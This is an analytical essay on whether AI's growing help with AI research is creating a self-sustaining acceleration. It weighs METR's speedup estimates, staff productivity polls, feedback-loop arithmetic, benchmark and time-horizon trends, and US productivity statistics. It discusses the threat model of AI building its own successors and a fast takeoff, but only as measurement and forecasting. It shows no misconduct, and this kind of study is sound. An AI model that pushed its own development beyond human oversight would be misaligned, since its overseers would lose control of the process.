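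Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. On the economists' calibration, if research effort really doubled, the loop would be above the threshold provided the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. But the productivity figures came from informal polls and interviews, and they are hard to reconcile with a pace of improvement that has only doubled. Either people overestimate their gains, or something other than their work limits progress. If labour has a weight of one-third, a 12-fold gain for staff raises research effort about 2.3-fold, which is much closer to what METR measured.

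METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Nearly three weeks later, on 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch story whose headline reported Anthropic's warning that it was very close to self-building AI. The warning is Anthropic's judgement about its near future rather than a measurement of current research.

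### Why a doubled pace does not settle the matter

A loop that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress much faster. Staff and computing keep growing for outside reasons, such as investment, and AI adds to the progress they bring. In the economists' calibration, the links multiply to 0.56. Each 1 percent of progress from outside inputs then leads to another 0.56 percent through AI's help, which leads to another 0.3 percent, and so on. The total is

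1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 percent

So even a loop this weak would eventually more than double the pace of progress, and the pace would then level off. METR's estimate of 1.9 is therefore compatible with both a loop below the threshold and the early part of a self-sustaining acceleration. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see the pace double again and again without faster growth in staff or computing.

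Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a loop can cross the threshold and then drop back below it, producing what they call a growth spurt. Suppose that half of the computing used to train a model goes to a step that AI can make more efficient and the other half to a step it can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first step, overall efficiency would only double.

### What the public measures show

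Public test scores show one clear acceleration, and it came before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Coding agents like Anthropic's did not appear until 2025, so progress can nearly double in speed without them.

Since then, the best public scores have risen at a steady rate of about 16 points a year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the feedback were strongly accelerating progress across the industry, these scores should be rising above the trend.

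One reason they might not be is that companies have unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but thinks its internal models rule that out. Another possible reason is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would make its own scores rise faster without raising the best score in the industry. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when other companies are included is consistent with this.

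More frequent model releases can also look like faster progress, because a graph of the best score then follows companies' actual ability more closely. Epoch AI allowed for this by drawing the trend in four ways, including one that fills in the gaps between releases, and fitting eight growth curves to each.

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up around 2024. METR originally estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others are around four months. But a self-sustaining acceleration would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

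The measurements become unreliable just when they would be most useful. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. Better tests still wouldn't isolate AI's contribution to progress, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. It argues that only evidence from inside companies can show that contribution.

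Computing prices might offer an indirect check. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing should become more expensive if better algorithms make each chip more valuable faster than manufacturers can add chips. In May 2026, he thought prices might be rising for this reason. But a rush of new customers would also raise prices, so we can't tell from prices alone whether better algorithms are the cause.

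### Whether the loop will lose strength

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, doubts that the feedback can lead to a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that AI is good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in the same model. Much of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last few percent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

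He also expects little benefit from very large numbers of AI agents. A researcher can gain a lot by supervising three or four, but few people could think of useful work for 300 every day. He therefore expects AI progress, in hindsight, to look more like a straight line than an exponential.

METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year. For that period, its finding deserves more weight than Lambert's argument because METR could look at internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a year is short compared with the many doublings that an intelligence explosion would need. Lambert could still be right that the feedback eventually weakens, even if wrong about 2027.

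### Productivity in the wider economy

American economic data show no clear acceleration so far. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures are erratic. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Growth over the past year was no faster than the average since 2019, and most of that period came before coding agents.

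Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's model predicts a fall when computers replace labour. But the share had been falling long before companies used AI widely, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The survey is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development inside AI companies.

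A wider effect should appear first in software, because AI agents are best at coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code is only one step in making software that people use. The same gap could exist inside AI companies, where more code speeds up progress only if it leads to better models.
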